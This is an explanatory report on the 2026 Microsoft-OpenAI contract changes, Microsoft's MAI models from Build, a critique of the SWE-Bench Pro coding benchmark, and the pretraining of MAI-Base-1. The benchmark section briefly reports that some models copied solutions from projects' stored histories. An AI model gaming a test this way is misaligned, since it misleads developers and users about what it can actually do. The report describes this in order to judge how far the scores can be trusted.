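Under the old terms, OpenAI could have ended its payments to Microsoft by declaring AGI and persuading the panel to agree. A fifth of OpenAI's revenue was at stake, so it had a strong financial reason to declare AGI early, and Microsoft had an equally strong reason to contest the claim. The test for AGI was vague enough that both could have argued their side in good faith.

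Microsoft now receives the payments even if OpenAI reaches AGI in 2027. Hood called the predictability "a real positive for us". OpenAI lost a possible early exit, but its payments now have a fixed end. Under the old terms, they could have continued well past 2030 if the panel had never verified AGI. Leaving the cap aside, the change favors Microsoft if AGI would have come before the end of 2030 and OpenAI if it would have come later. OpenAI also got out of exclusivity without having to prove that it had built AGI.

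Foley reads the amendment as removing the AGI clause. That is right for the revenue share, and AGI no longer affects exclusivity because the license is now non-exclusive. It is unclear from the published terms whether a finding of AGI could still affect Microsoft's research rights.

### How a capped revenue share works

The companies did not publish the cap. On May 11 The Information reported that it was $38 billion, citing one person with knowledge of the arrangement, and Reuters could not immediately verify the figure. The payment for any one year is the smaller of two amounts:

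payment = the smaller of (20% × the year's sales) and (cap − total already paid)

The table below applies this rule with a cap of $38 billion. The sales figures are invented, and the running total of payments starts from zero in 2026, although the real cap may include earlier payments. All amounts are in billions of dollars.

| Year | OpenAI's sales | 20 percent of sales | Payment to Microsoft | Total paid |
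|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 30 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 2027 | 50 | 10 | 10 | 16 |
| 2028 | 70 | 14 | 14 | 30 |
| 2029 | 100 | 20 | 8 | 38 |
| 2030 | 140 | 28 | 0 | 38 |

In this example, OpenAI reaches the cap during 2029, when its sales since the start of the count total $190 billion. After that, it pays Microsoft no further share. Microsoft collects $38 billion over the five years instead of $78 billion, so the effective rate falls from 20 percent to just under 10 percent.

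If OpenAI's sales stayed at $30 billion a year, it would pay Microsoft $30 billion in total and the cap would make no difference. Microsoft therefore still receives less if OpenAI sells less than expected, but if OpenAI sells much more, Microsoft gains little beyond being paid sooner. Microsoft's 27 percent stake in OpenAI offsets part of the loss from the cap. In the earlier example, the cap lets OpenAI keep an extra $40 billion. If each dollar OpenAI keeps adds a dollar to its value, Microsoft's net loss is closer to $29 billion.

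The cap also made OpenAI more attractive to investors by limiting a large expense. The Information's report connected the cap with OpenAI's plans to go public. In June, OpenAI said it had filed confidentially for an IPO, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*.

### Who got the better deal

Bloomberg Law's headline described OpenAI as breaking free, while Insider Monkey's described Microsoft as opening the door but keeping the keys. Analysts at Directions on Microsoft, the research firm that published Foley's article, were also divided. Wes Miller thought the new terms might distract regilators worried about Microsoft locking customers in, and saw them as an admission that neither company was clearly in the lead any more. David Berry emphasized that Microsoft was reducing its exposure to OpenAI and could now choose the best models to offer, including Anthropic's, which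 he considered arguably the industry leader.

After April 27, OpenAI no longer had to send Amazon's stateless API calls to Azure, as it was still promising to do in February. Foley suggests that Microsoft was approving what was already happening, since OpenAI had arrangements with both Google and Amazon. This understates the change, because the Google deal was for computing power to run OpenAI's services, and the Amazon arrangement had included the Azure requirement.

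Still, exclusivity was worth less to Microsoft in 2026 than it had been in 2023. It would have ended with AGI anyway, and defending it might have required a lawsuit against one of Microsoft's largest customers. Microsoft also had too little computing capacity to meet demand for Azure, and Hood said on the April call that she expected the shortage to last at least through 2026. During the shortage, Microsoft loses little when an OpenAI customer goes to AWS, because it can sell the same capacity to someone else. The loss could grow once Microsoft has built enough data centers to meet demand.

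Microsoft also had a financial interest in OpenAI's sales on other clouds. Foley reports that Microsoft's backlog of cloud orders had reached $625 billion by the end of 2025 and that OpenAI accounted for 45 percent of it, or about $281 billion. OpenAI can pay for those orders only if its revenue grows enormously or investors continue to fund it. Some market watchers were already worried about OpenAI's path to profit, and limiting its sales to protect Azure's exclusivity would have made profit harder to reach.

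On the published terms, Microsoft seems to have made a reasonable trade. It gave up exclusivity, which was becoming harder to defend, in return for lower costs and more predictable income. The unknown size of the cap is the main reason for doubt. But the deal did little to reduce Microsoft's technical dependence on OpenAI's models, which its competitors could now sell too. Microsoft would have to train its own language model to offer one that other clouds could not get without its permission.

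### OpenAI as a customer

Microsoft's annual report shows $24.1 billion in revenue from its commercial agreements with OpenAI in the year to June 2026, with $6 billion still owed by OpenAI at the end of the year, according to the Polish technology site CentrumXP. That is far more than the $9.5 billion that a Microsoft executive gave at the Musk trial for the whole relationship, so the executive must have used an earlier cutoff or a narrower definition. OpenAI's $250 billion Azure commitment remained in place after the April amendment. The annual report also shows that Microsoft had paid $11.9 billion of the $13 billion it had committed to invest.

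In the next quarter, which ended on September 30, Microsoft earned $10 billion from OpenAI, up from an average of about $6 billion over the previous four quarters. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) noted that this was more than Microsoft made from Xbox, from search and advertising, or from Windows PC licensing and Surface devices. It was about 11 percent of Microsoft's total revenue. Microsoft was becoming more dependent on OpenAI as a customer even as it tried to reduce its dependence on OpenAI's models.

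The totals combine payments for Azure with OpenAI's revenue share, and in late October, 24matins' *OpenAI rapporte 10 milliards de dollars à Microsoft en seulement trois mois* (2026) still described the breakdown as unclear. Without it, outsiders cannot work out how close OpenAI is to the cap. CBS News described the June share filing as confidential, so it did not make the contract public at the time. As of early December 2026, the companies do not appear to have amended the contract again or gone to court over it.

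## June 2026: the seven models announced at Build

Suleyman presented seven Microsoft models at Build on June 2, 2026. GeekWire interpreted the announcement as a plan to rely less on OpenAI and Anthropic, which also have close ties to Microsoft's competitors. Only two of the seven, MAI-Thinking-1 and MAI-Code-1-Flash, are language models, the kind Copilot mainly relies on. The other five work with images and sound.

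Microsoft AI called all seven models new. Customers could buy only four of them in Foundry that day, and none of those four was a language model.

| Model | Task | Relation to earlier models | Price | Status on June 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAI-Thinking-1 | Reasoning and programming | New | Undisclosed | Private preview |
| MAI-Code-1-Flash | Programming | New | $0.75 per million input tokens, $4.50 per million output tokens | Reaching some GitHub Copilot users |
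| MAI-Image-2.5 | Making and editing images | Successor to MAI-Image-2 | $47 per million tokens of image output | On sale |
| MAI-Image-2.5-Flash | Same, faster | Cheaper version of MAI-Image-2.5 | $19.50 per million tokens of image output | On sale |
| MAI-Transcribe-1.5 | Speech to text | Successor to MAI-Transcribe-1 | $0.36 per hour of audio | On sale |
| MAI-Voice-2 | Text to speech | Successor to MAI-Voice-1 | $22 per million characters | On sale |
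| MAI-Voice-2-Flash | Same, faster | Cheaper version of MAI-Voice-2 | None yet | "Coming soon" |

MAI-Thinking-1 is the flagship and the Microsoft AI division's first in-house reasoning model. It has about 1 trillion parameters, 35 billion of them active, and can take in 256,000 tokens at once, enough for a 600-page document, according to Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI Thinking 1* (2026). It scored 52.8 percent on SWE-Bench Pro, a programming test on which Microsoft AI rated it level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. *Microsoft Strikes Out on Its Own* lists its price as undisclosed. In the keynote, published as Microsoft AI's *Microsoft Build 2026* (2026), Suleyman said there was "plenty more work to do as we get it into production". Microsoft had opened a public preview by August 12.

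### MAI-Code-1-Flash

Suleyman told the Build audience that the smaller language model, MAI-Code-1-Flash, had "just 5B parameters", and GeekWire repeated the figure. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Code-1-Flash model card* (2026) lists 137 billion. The 5 billion are only the active parameters, the ones used to process each token. A server still has to keep all 137 billion in memory, because the next token may need a different set of sub-networks. At one byte per parameter, the weights alone take up 137 gigabytes, more than a single Nvidia H100 chip can hold. The model is therefore cheap to run in a data center, where many users share the memory, but far too big for an ordinary laptop.

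Microsoft AI trained the model inside GitHub Copilot's harness, the software that connects a model to its tools. When the model writes a request to open a file or run a test, the harness carries it out and returns the result. Each harness has its own tools and formats, so a model trained in one tends to make fewer mistakes there. Microsoft owns GitHub, so it could train the model in the same harness that Copilot's customers use.

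The training ran from March to May 2026. Microsoft AI began with a version of MAI-Thinking-1 saved partway through its training and lightly fine-tuned it to follow instructions and keep to the right format. It then trained the model on about 2 million synthetic programming tasks, starting with the simpler ones. In the last stage, it used reinforcement learning in more than 150,000 environments, each of which provided a task and a way to check the result.

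Microsoft AI does not explain in the card how it turned a saved version of a model with about 1 trillion parameters into one with 137 billion. It may have used the large model to train a smaller one. Microsoft AI's *Data Summary for MAI-Code-1-Flash* (2026) lists "RKLD" data from the middle of training, and RKLD usually stands for reverse Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure used to train one model to match another's predictions. Such self-distillation would be consistent with Microsoft AI's statement that it did not distill from other companies' models.

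Microsoft AI trained the model partly on prompts from Copilot customers on the Free, Pro and Pro+ plans who had not opted out, after filtering out identifying information. The model wrote its own answers to these prompts during reinforcement learning. Microsoft AI did not fine-tune it to reproduce Copilot's answers, many of which came from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, because that would have been distillation. Microsoft AI did use models including OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5 to prepare the data by labeling and sorting text and writing descriptions of publicly available code.

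### What SWE-Bench Pro measures

Microsoft AI's main evidence for the model is its score on SWE-Bench Pro, which the data company Scale AI built from real software projects. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,865 problems from 41 projects. Each problem is based on two consecutive versions of a project's code, the later of which fixed a bug or added a feature. The model receives the earlier version and a written description of what to change. It passes if its changes satisfy tests that the old code failed and do not break anything that already worked. The score is the percentage of problems it solves on the first attempt.

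These tasks are larger than those in the older SWE-Bench Verified, where 161 of the 500 problems need only one or two changed lines. The reference solutions in SWE-Bench Pro average 107 lines across four files, and every one changes at least ten lines. Scale AI published 731 of the problems and kept the rest private. It drew the public ones from projects with copyleft licenses, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to share its code on the same terms. Scale AI hoped that AI developers would leave such code out of their training data. Microsoft AI lists GitHub's public repositories in its data summary and does not mention excluding any by license, although it did filter its data to remove test problems.

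Microsoft AI compared the model with Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's small model from 2025, and ran both in Copilot's harness:

| Test | MAI-Code-1-Flash | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Tokens per task, MAI | Tokens per task, Haiku | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified | 71.6% | 66.6% | 10,800 | 27,300 | 60% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 51.2% | 35.2% | 28,000 | 29,800 | 6% |
| SWE-Bench Multilingual | 65.5% | 62.7% | 15,300 | 17,200 | 11% |
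| Terminal Bench 2 | 54.8% | 41.6% | 21,600 | 25,000 | 14% |

On the 731 public problems, the SWE-Bench Pro scores would mean that MAI-Code-1-Flash solved about 374 and Haiku 4.5 about 257, a gap much too wide to be luck. But only MAI-Code-1-Flash had trained in the harness used for the test. When Deng and colleagues tested Haiku 4.5 in a different harness, it solved 39.5 percent, which would cut the lead from 16 points to about 12. The comparison is most useful to someone choosing a model inside Copilot, and it probably overstates MAI-Code-1-Flash's advantage elsewhere.

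Among open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b is a close match in size, with about 117 billion parameters and 5.1 billion active, so it should cost about as much to run per token. In Scale AI's results from September 2025, it solved 16.2 percent of the problems, with a limit of 50 steps per problem and a harness that neither company had designed. Those conditions and the progress all developers made in the following months must account for some of the 35-point difference. A comparison with open-weight models from the spring of 2026 would be a harder test, but Microsoft AI included none in the model card.

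In July, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported an audit of the benchmark's public problems and estimated that about 30 percent were broken. Some tests rejected correct solutions because they required details missing from the task description, while others accepted incomplete work. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation to use the benchmark, on which the best score had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months.

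Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' stored histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026) explains that another developer changed the test software to prevent such copying. Microsoft AI mentions no such precaution in its model card. Broken problems affect both models, so MAI-Code-1-Flash's lead over Haiku is more trustworthy than the 51.2 percent score.

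### Tokens, price and rollout

Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI-Code-1-Flash* (2026) says that the model solves "harder problems with up to 60% fewer tokens". The 60 percent figure comes from SWE-Bench Verified, which has easier problems than SWE-Bench Pro, where the saving was 6 percent. The difference is consistent with the model's training, in which Microsoft AI taught it to keep answers short on simple requests and use more tokens on difficult ones. Customers with hard tasks should therefore expect a saving much smaller than 60 percent.

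The price per token was also only a little lower. GitHub's *How model pricing works* lists MAI-Code-1-Flash at $0.75 per million input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens, while GitHub charges $1.00 and $5.00 for Haiku 4.5. If the tokens in Microsoft AI's table are all output, an average SWE-Bench Pro problem costs about 13 cents with MAI-Code-1-Flash and 15 cents with Haiku. On SWE-Bench Verified, the costs are about 5 cents and 14 cents. Input tokens would add to these costs, and can add a good deal when a model reads through a large project.

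Microsoft AI's other results also favored its own model, with one exception. MAI-Code-1-Flash scored 92.5 percent on AIME 2026, a mathematics competition, against Haiku's 83.3. It scored 75.0 against 46.1 on IF Bench, which measures how precisely a model follows instructions. Microsoft AI's table shows Haiku slightly ahead, 36.6 to 36.4, on Artifacts Bench, a test of visual programming, which contradicts Microsoft AI's claim that its model won there too.

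At Build, Suleyman described MAI-Code-1-Flash as one of the default models in Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor. At first it reached about 10 percent of individual users, who could select it themselves or use Copilot's automatic setting, which might choose it for them. GitHub (2026) recommended it for "lightweight coding workflows".

On June 18, GitHub extended MAI-Code-1-Flash to Copilot's command-line tool and mobile app and to other companies' code editors (*MAI-Code-1-Flash available on more Copilot surfaces*, 2026). Business customers got it on June 26, although an administrator first had to switch it on (*MAI-Code-1-Flash for Copilot Business and Copilot Enterprise*, 2026). GitHub scheduled the model's retirement for September 10, in favor of version 1.1.

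### Images

Microsoft announced MAI-Image-2.5 a week before the conference, in Microsoft AI's *MAI-Image-2.5 launches at No. 3 on Arena* (2026). At Build, it put the model on sale and added the Flash version.

The ranking comes from Arena, formerly called LMArena, whose visitors vote between pairs of images without knowing which models made them. Arena turns the votes into scores, and the difference between two scores gives the share of votes that the higher-rated model should win:

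expected share = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−difference ÷ 400))

MAI-Image-2.5 scored 1,403 for editing a single image, with a margin of error of 9 points, and Google's Nano Banana 2 scored 1,389, with a margin of 4. By the formula, voters would prefer Microsoft's model about 52 percent of the time, a lead so small that few users would notice it. The Decoder's *Build 2026* (2026), under a headline about Microsoft topping Google, reports that MAI-Image-2.5 took second place in editing behind OpenAI's GPT-Image-2.

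The better model, MAI-Image-2.5, costs $47 per million tokens of image output, 42 percent more than MAI-Image-2 at $33. The Flash version costs $19.50. Microsoft AI's *MAI Image 2.5 launches at No. 2 for image editing on Arena* says the model makes pictures for slides in PowerPoint and is being gradually introduced in OneDrive, Microsoft's file storage service, where people can use it to remove unwanted objects from photos.

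### Transcription

MAI-Transcribe-1.5 covers 43 languages, up from 25. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Transcribe-1.5 Model Card* (2026) reports an average word error rate of 4.86 percent on the multilingual FLEURS test, compared with 5.53 percent for ElevenLabs' Scribe v2, 5.63 percent for Google's Gemini Flash-Lite and 5.73 percent for OpenAI's model. Like its predecessor, it had the best average among the models compared but did not lead in every language, coming first in 18 of the 43. The earlier model's average error rate was lower, at 3.8 percent, but it covered only 25 languages. If accuracy in those 25 stayed the same, the error rate in the 18 new ones averages about 6.3 percent.

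Suleyman called MAI-Transcribe-1.5 the best transcription model in the world, but Artificial Analysis, which tests only English, ranked it third. Artificial Analysis' *Microsoft has released MAI-Transcribe-1.5* (2026) reports an error rate of 2.4 percent, behind Alibaba's Fun-Realtime-ASR-preview at 1.7 and Scribe v2 at 2.2. The model stood out more for its speed. It processed audio at about 276 times real time, or an hour in 13 seconds, more than twice as fast as the next fastest of the ten most accurate models. In April, Artificial Analysis' *MAI-Transcribe-1* (2026) had reported 69 times real time for the earlier version. The price per hour of audio did not change.

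Customers can also give the model a list of up to 200 names or technical terms to recognize. In an example from Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI-Transcribe-1.5* (2026), the model transcribed the Irish name Aoife as "Oif" and the Mexican name Xochitl as "Societal" without the list, but got both right with it. Microsoft AI measured up to 30 percent fewer errors with this feature.

The model could not yet tell speakers apart or transcribe a continuous live stream. Those gaps limited its use in meetings and call centers, although Microsoft was already adding it to Teams and to its call-center software, Dynamics 365 Contact Center.

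### Speech

Microsoft AI did not rank MAI-Voice-2 against competitors. *Introducing MAI-Voice-2* (2026) instead reports the company's own listening tests. Listeners preferred the new model to MAI-Voice-1 in 72 percent of 2,500 comparisons. In another test, with 2,222 responses across 11 languages, 45.5 percent preferred the synthetic speech, 44 percent preferred recordings of real people, and the rest had no preference. This result is good evidence that the model sounds pleasant, but weaker evidence for the company's claim that its speech is "indistinguishable" from a recording of the same voice, because people can like two voices equally and still know which one is human.

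MAI-Voice-2 speaks 15 languages and costs the same as the earlier model, which spoke only English. It can also copy a voice from a recording of 5 to 60 seconds. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Voice-2 Model Card* (2026) requires customers to apply to Microsoft for this feature and upload a recorded statement of consent from the speaker.

MAI-Voice-2-Flash is for voice agents, which need to reply almost immediately. Microsoft counted it among the seven models at Build but did not release it until late July, when Microsoft AI published *Introducing MAI-Image-2.5-Pro and MAI-Voice-2-Flash*.

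### Sales through other companies

Microsoft also planned to offer MAI models outside its own cloud, through OpenRouter and two companies that run AI models for developers, Fireworks and Baseten. OpenRouter got MAI-Image-2.5, MAI-Transcribe-1.5 and MAI-Voice-2, and listed the voice model on the day of the announcement at Microsoft's price. Microsoft AI named Baseten as a host for MAI-Thinking-1 but did not specify a model for Fireworks. MAI-Code-1-Flash was available only in GitHub Copilot.

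Suleyman wrote that developers would be able to adjust the models' weights themselves for the first time. Frontier Tuning, Microsoft's service for adapting a model to one organization's work, is also based on adjusting the weights. Microsoft could offer all this without another company's permission because it owned the models. It had just lost its exclusive right to OpenAI's models, and it chose not to keep its own exclusive to Azure, probably because, as a newcomer, it needed users for its models more than it needed another exclusive product for Azure.

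### The Mayo Clinic agreement

On the same day, Microsoft announced that it would develop a medical AI model with Mayo Clinic, a non-profit hospital system. Mayo Clinic will contribute medical expertise and patient records with identifying details removed, and Microsoft will contribute AI technology and engineers. The partners want the model to help doctors diagnose patients earlier and choose treatments. Mayo Clinic's doctors will use it first, and Microsoft plans to sell other organizations access through Foundry once the partners have validated it.

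Mayo Clinic will own the model, which it presented as a way to protect patients' trust and keep responsible control of their data. Microsoft's role is a little like the one it had with OpenAI, in that it supplies computing and engineering and sells access to a model its partner owns. But Microsoft's researchers will help build this model, which will give them experience they did not get from the OpenAI license. Neither partner disclosed a release date, the financial terms or whether Microsoft may use what it learns from Mayo Clinic's data in its other models.

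## How the base model behind MAI-Thinking-1 was trained

Microsoft published a 109-page technical report, *MAI-Thinking-1*, alongside the model of the same name. Much of the report covers MAI-Base-1, the base model that Microsoft AI pre-trained and then turned into MAI-Thinking-1, mainly through reinforcement learning. A base model can continue a text and has learned a great deal from its training data, but it does not yet behave like an assistant. Microsoft had mostly left the pre-training of large models to OpenAI, so the report is the best available evidence of how well Microsoft can now do it.

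### The "hill-climbing machine"

Microsoft AI subtitled the report *Building a Hill-Climbing Machine*. In computing, hill climbing is a simple way to search for a good design by repeatedly making a small change, measuring the result, and keeping the change if the score improves. Microsoft AI uses the phrase for its whole process of making models. The "machine" consists of the data pipelines, training software, practice tasks, tests and safety checks that let its researchers find out whether a change helped. In the Semafor interview *Microsoft's AI chief on the greatest game of catchup ever played*, Suleyman said developers have to turn messy real-world work "into something that has a score".

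The method can raise a score without improving the product, and because it searches in small steps, it can miss a very different design that would have done better. In pre-training, one full-size trial occupies thousands of chips for weeks, so researchers have to test most ideas on small models and then judge whether the benefit will hold in a large one. Much of Microsoft AI's work on MAI-Base-1 went into making that judgment more reliable.

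### The architecture

MAI-Base-1 is a transformer, the standard design for language models, and has 78 layers. Each layer first applies attention, which lets a token draw on information from earlier tokens, and then a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. The model has 962 billion parameters and uses 34.7 billion of them to process any one token. Microsoft rounds these numbers to 1 trillion and 35 billion.

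The feed-forward networks alternate between two kinds from layer to layer. Half are dense, so every token passes through the whole network. The other half are each split into 512 experts, and a small component called a router picks eight of them for each token. The published dimensions imply that the experts hold about 942 billion parameters, or 98 percent of the model, but that each token uses fewer than 15 billion of those. This design provides much of the capacity of a very large model with the arithmetic of a far smaller one, but, as with MAI-Code-1-Flash, it doesn't save memory.

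The experts are spread across many chips, so each token's data has to travel to the eight experts the router picked and back. MAI-Base-1 compresses the data before sending it, from 6,656 numbers per token to 3,072. This more than halves the traffic between chips and makes each expert smaller.

Attention takes a lot of computation in long texts because each token may have to be compared with every token before it. To reduce this computation, MAI-Base-1 uses local attention in five of every six layers, which limits each token to a window of 512 tokens. Every sixth layer uses global attention, which covers the whole text. The 13 global layers can still bring in information from far back, while the 65 local layers do a small and nearly fixed amount of computation per token.

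The five-to-one pattern also saves memory. While a model writes, the server stores intermediate results for earlier tokens to avoid recalculating them. For a text of 262,144 tokens, the longest that MAI-Base-1 accepts, these results would take up about 84 gigabytes at two bytes per number if all 78 layers used global attention. With the five-to-one pattern, they take up about 14 gigabytes. Both figures already include a tenfold saving from having groups of ten attention units share their stored results.

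Microsoft AI took most of these ideas from published research. The five-to-one pattern comes from Google's Gemma 3, and *LLM Architecture Gallery* lists a model from November 2026 that still uses it. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes another model that mixes local and global attention. Microsoft AI also used OpenAI's publicly available tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Its own tokenizers had given somewhat better results, but OpenAI's worked more easily with Microsoft AI's existing tools. Microsoft AI still needed the skill to choose among known techniques and make them work together on thousands of chips.

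### The scaling ladder

To make those choices, Microsoft AI built what it calls a scaling ladder, a series of models with the same design in different sizes. The number of layers determines almost everything else about each model. The smallest has 12 layers and 365 million active parameters, and the largest has 78 layers and 35.6 billion. MAI-Base-1 is a slightly adjusted version of the largest.

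Researchers train a proposed design at several sizes, keeping the number of training tokens per active parameter constant, and compare the results with those of the current design. If the change still improves results at larger sizes, it becomes part of the next ladder. Most architecture tests used 100 to 200 tokens per active parameter. The final run used about 865, far more than would produce the best model for a given amount of training compute. Microsoft AI accepted the higher training cost because it wanted a fairly compact model that would be cheap to run for many users.

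Microsoft AI needs a score for the ladder that also works for small models, so it uses loss. A model's loss is lower, and better, when it assigns higher probability to each actual next token in text it was not trained on. Loss takes little compute to calculate because the model does not have to generate any text. It also avoids a common problem with multiple-choice quizzes, which a small model may fail despite having the relevant knowledge because it has not learned how the format works.

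The test texts come from nearly 40 collections, including Microsoft's private code and solutions to graduate-level problems that it commissioned. Microsoft AI combines the results with fixed weights: 50 percent for coding, 17.5 percent each for mathematics and for other science and engineering, 10 percent for general knowledge and 5 percent for languages other than English. A design that improves coding can therefore outscore others even if it does little for those languages. Microsoft AI acknowledges that nobody yet knows which pre-training measurements best predict how useful the finished model will be.

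### Efficiency gain

For each ladder, the researchers fit a curve that relates loss to the cost of training:

L = f(C) = A·C^(−α) + E

Here L is the loss and C is the cost, usually counted in arithmetic operations. E is the loss that would remain however much anyone spent. A sets the size of the part that training can remove, and α sets how fast that part shrinks. When a new design reaches a loss L′ at a cost C′, its efficiency gain is:

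EG = f⁻¹(L′) ÷ C′

The numerator is the computation the old design would need to reach the same loss. A gain of 1.3 means the old design would need 30 percent more computation than the new one.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the old design follows L = 0.5·C^(−0.1) + 1, where C is in units of 10²¹ operations. At a cost of 100 its loss is 1.3155. A new design reaches 1.3073 at the same cost. Solving the curve for the old design's cost at that loss gives:

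f⁻¹(1.3073) = (0.5 ÷ 0.3073)¹⁰ ≈ 130

EG = 130 ÷ 100 = 1.3

The loss fell by only 0.008, but that is equivalent to using 30 percent more computation. Differences in loss are also hard to compare between model sizes. On this curve, a design tested with 1 unit of computation has to lower the loss by 0.013 for a gain of 1.3. With 100 units, the same reduction would be a gain of about 1.5, because the loss becomes harder to reduce as models get better.

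In *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, researchers at MIT FutureTech found that most of the innovations they tested brought small gains that stayed the same at every scale. A few brought gains that grew with computation, and these accounted for most of the improvement in pre-training efficiency over the past decade. A laboratory that measured gains only in small models could easily discard the most valuable ideas.

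Microsoft AI also calculates the gain using training time instead of operations. An essay on the technical report, *Microsoft AI's MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), explains that both calculations are useful because a design that saves operations but not time may be good but need more software work.

The two measures gave conflicting results on where to put the experts. Many developers put them in every layer, so Microsoft AI compared that layout with its own alternating one. It kept the ratio of total to active parameters similar and tested the every-layer layout with and without a shared expert, which every token uses.

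| Layout | Gain in operations | Gain in training time |
|---|---|---|
| Alternating dense and expert layers (baseline) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Experts in every layer, 8 of 384 per token | 0.94 | 0.73 |
| Experts in every layer, 7 of 384 plus one shared | 1.03 | 0.82 |

The rival layout needed slightly less arithmetic when it had a shared expert, but Microsoft AI chose the alternating layout because it reached the same loss in 18 percent less time. This result is less general than it looks because the models compared had at most 2.6 billion active parameters, and timings favor whichever design a company's engineers have already optimized. The choice made sense for Microsoft's software and chips, but another company might reasonably choose differently.

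Microsoft AI also tested different numbers of experts per layer, with eight active per token in each case. Its charts show a gain of about 1.19 for 512 experts and 1.35 for 1,024, compared with 256. It chose 512 to keep training and running the model efficient. Using 1,024 would have nearly doubled the memory needed to hold the model.

### Five generations

MAI-Base-1 was the fifth generation of the design. In the second, each expert accepted only a limited number of tokens at a time. The third removed the limit, which made it easier to spread the work among experts. The fourth raised the number of experts from 192 to 512 and the number used per token from four to eight, and introduced the compression described above. Relative to the second generation, the efficiency gain was 1.40 in the third and 1.69 in both the fourth and fifth. The fifth mainly enlarged the model, from 23 billion to 35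 billion active parameters.

New designs usually ran slowly at first, so a team that looked only at speed in the first week might have abandoned a better model. When engineers first ran the fourth generation, utilization, the share of a chip's theoretical speed that goes into useful arithmetic, fell from 22 percent to 16 percent. The drop occurred because the smaller experts left the chips waiting for instructions. Faster attention software and fewer delays brought utilization back to 20 percent.

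### The data mix that won small and lost large

While working on an earlier generation of models, Microsoft AI found a case in which one mixture of training data beat another in a small model but not in a large one. Developers commonly assume that such rankings hold as models get larger.

Microsoft AI prepared two mixtures of training data. One was about half code, and the other had much more material from science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM). In models with 5 billion active parameters, the STEM-heavy mixture did better on STEM texts. Microsoft AI then trained a model with 23 billion active parameters on each mixture for about 20 trillion tokens, keeping everything else the same. The STEM-heavy mixture led on the same STEM texts early on, but the code-heavy mixture overtook it about midway through training and stayed ahead.

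The researchers suspect the cause was two data sources that contained good STEM material but had many near-duplicates and little variety. These sources made up 11.8 percent of the STEM-heavy mixture and 0.3 percent of the other, or roughly 2.4 trillion and 60 billion tokens out of 20 trillion. A small model could keep learning from such material for a long time, but a larger one would learn what it could sooner and gain little from further repetition.

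This explanation fits the timing well. The STEM-heavy mixture was ahead at first even in the larger model, so size alone cannot have caused the reversal. The length of training must have mattered too, as it would if the data became less useful as training went on. Microsoft AI presents the explanation as a hypothesis and does not report the direct test, a run with only those two sources removed.

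### What went into the final mix

After this result, Microsoft AI paid closer attention to how each mixture performed as models grew. It sorted its data into about ten categories and alternated between searching for better proportions within one category and a better balance among all of them. It allowed no dataset to appear more than eight times. It then trained the most promising mixtures with about 2.8 times as much computation, and which one performed best no longer changed with scale.

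The result was a training run of 30 trillion tokens, more than half of them code:

| Source | Share of training | Tokens used in training (trillions) | Distinct tokens (trillions) | Average passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 54.6% | 16.4 | 7.4 | 2.22 |
| STEM | 15.8% | 4.7 | 2.2 | 2.17 |
| Mathematics | 5.4% | 1.6 | 0.3 | 5.28 |
| Books and journals | 3.1% | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.65 |
| PDFs | 4.7% | 1.4 | 2.7 | 0.53 |
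| Web text | 14.9% | 4.5 | 8.1 | 0.55 |
| Other multilingual text | 1.6% | 0.5 | 8.1 | 0.06 |
| Total | 100% | 30.0 | 29.2 | 1.03 |

Where the number of passes is below one, Microsoft AI used only part of the data. It repeated its small set of mathematics data more than five times and left almost all of its general multilingual text unused. The table understates the amount of some kinds of material because each dataset appears only once, in the first row that fits. For instance, a French physics text counts as STEM rather than multilingual text.

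The training data emphasizes code because coding has half the weight in the scoring formula. Most of the code comes from public GitHub repositories. Only about 1.3 trillion tokens are ordinary files. Another 4.5 trillion come from commits, which record individual changes to a program, and 1.2 trillion from pull requests, in which programmers propose and discuss changes. For commits, the model receives the old version of the files as context but trains only on the change. It therefore practices editing existing programs, as programming tests such as SWE-Bench Pro require.

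Large models easily memorize text that is repeated many times in their training data, so Microsoft AI removed exact copies, near-copies and web pages built from a shared template. It also removed independently written documents with essentially the same content, such as thousands of student solutions to one classic programming exercise. The web pages came from Microsoft AI's own crawler and the public archive Common Crawl, and the company tried to exclude pages written by AI.

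The training data ends in June 2025 for GitHub code, September 2025 for web pages, December 2025 for PDFs, and March 2026 for books and journals. Microsoft AI's *MAI Thinking 1 Model Card* gives a single date, July 2025, which matches none of these. The June date matters most to programmers, because the model may not know about software released after it.

### Mid-training

After pre-training, Microsoft AI trained the model in two shorter phases, known as mid-training, to prepare it for reinforcement learning and longer texts. The company filtered the existing data for quality, added no new sources, and changed the mix to 55 percent code, 35 percent STEM and mathematics, and 10 percent everything else.

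| Phase | Tokens | Longest text, in tokens | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 30 trillion | 16,384 | 8,192 |
| Mid-training, phase 1 | 3.4 trillion | 65,536 | 8,192 |
| Mid-training, phase 2 | 150 billion | 262,144 | 4,096 |

From the PDFs, Microsoft AI selected documents that work through an argument or analysis and dropped those that only state facts. It also set stricter limits on sources that the model seemed to have memorized. To find these sources, the company measured how much of the recent improvement on each one came from tokens that the model already predicted with near-certainty.

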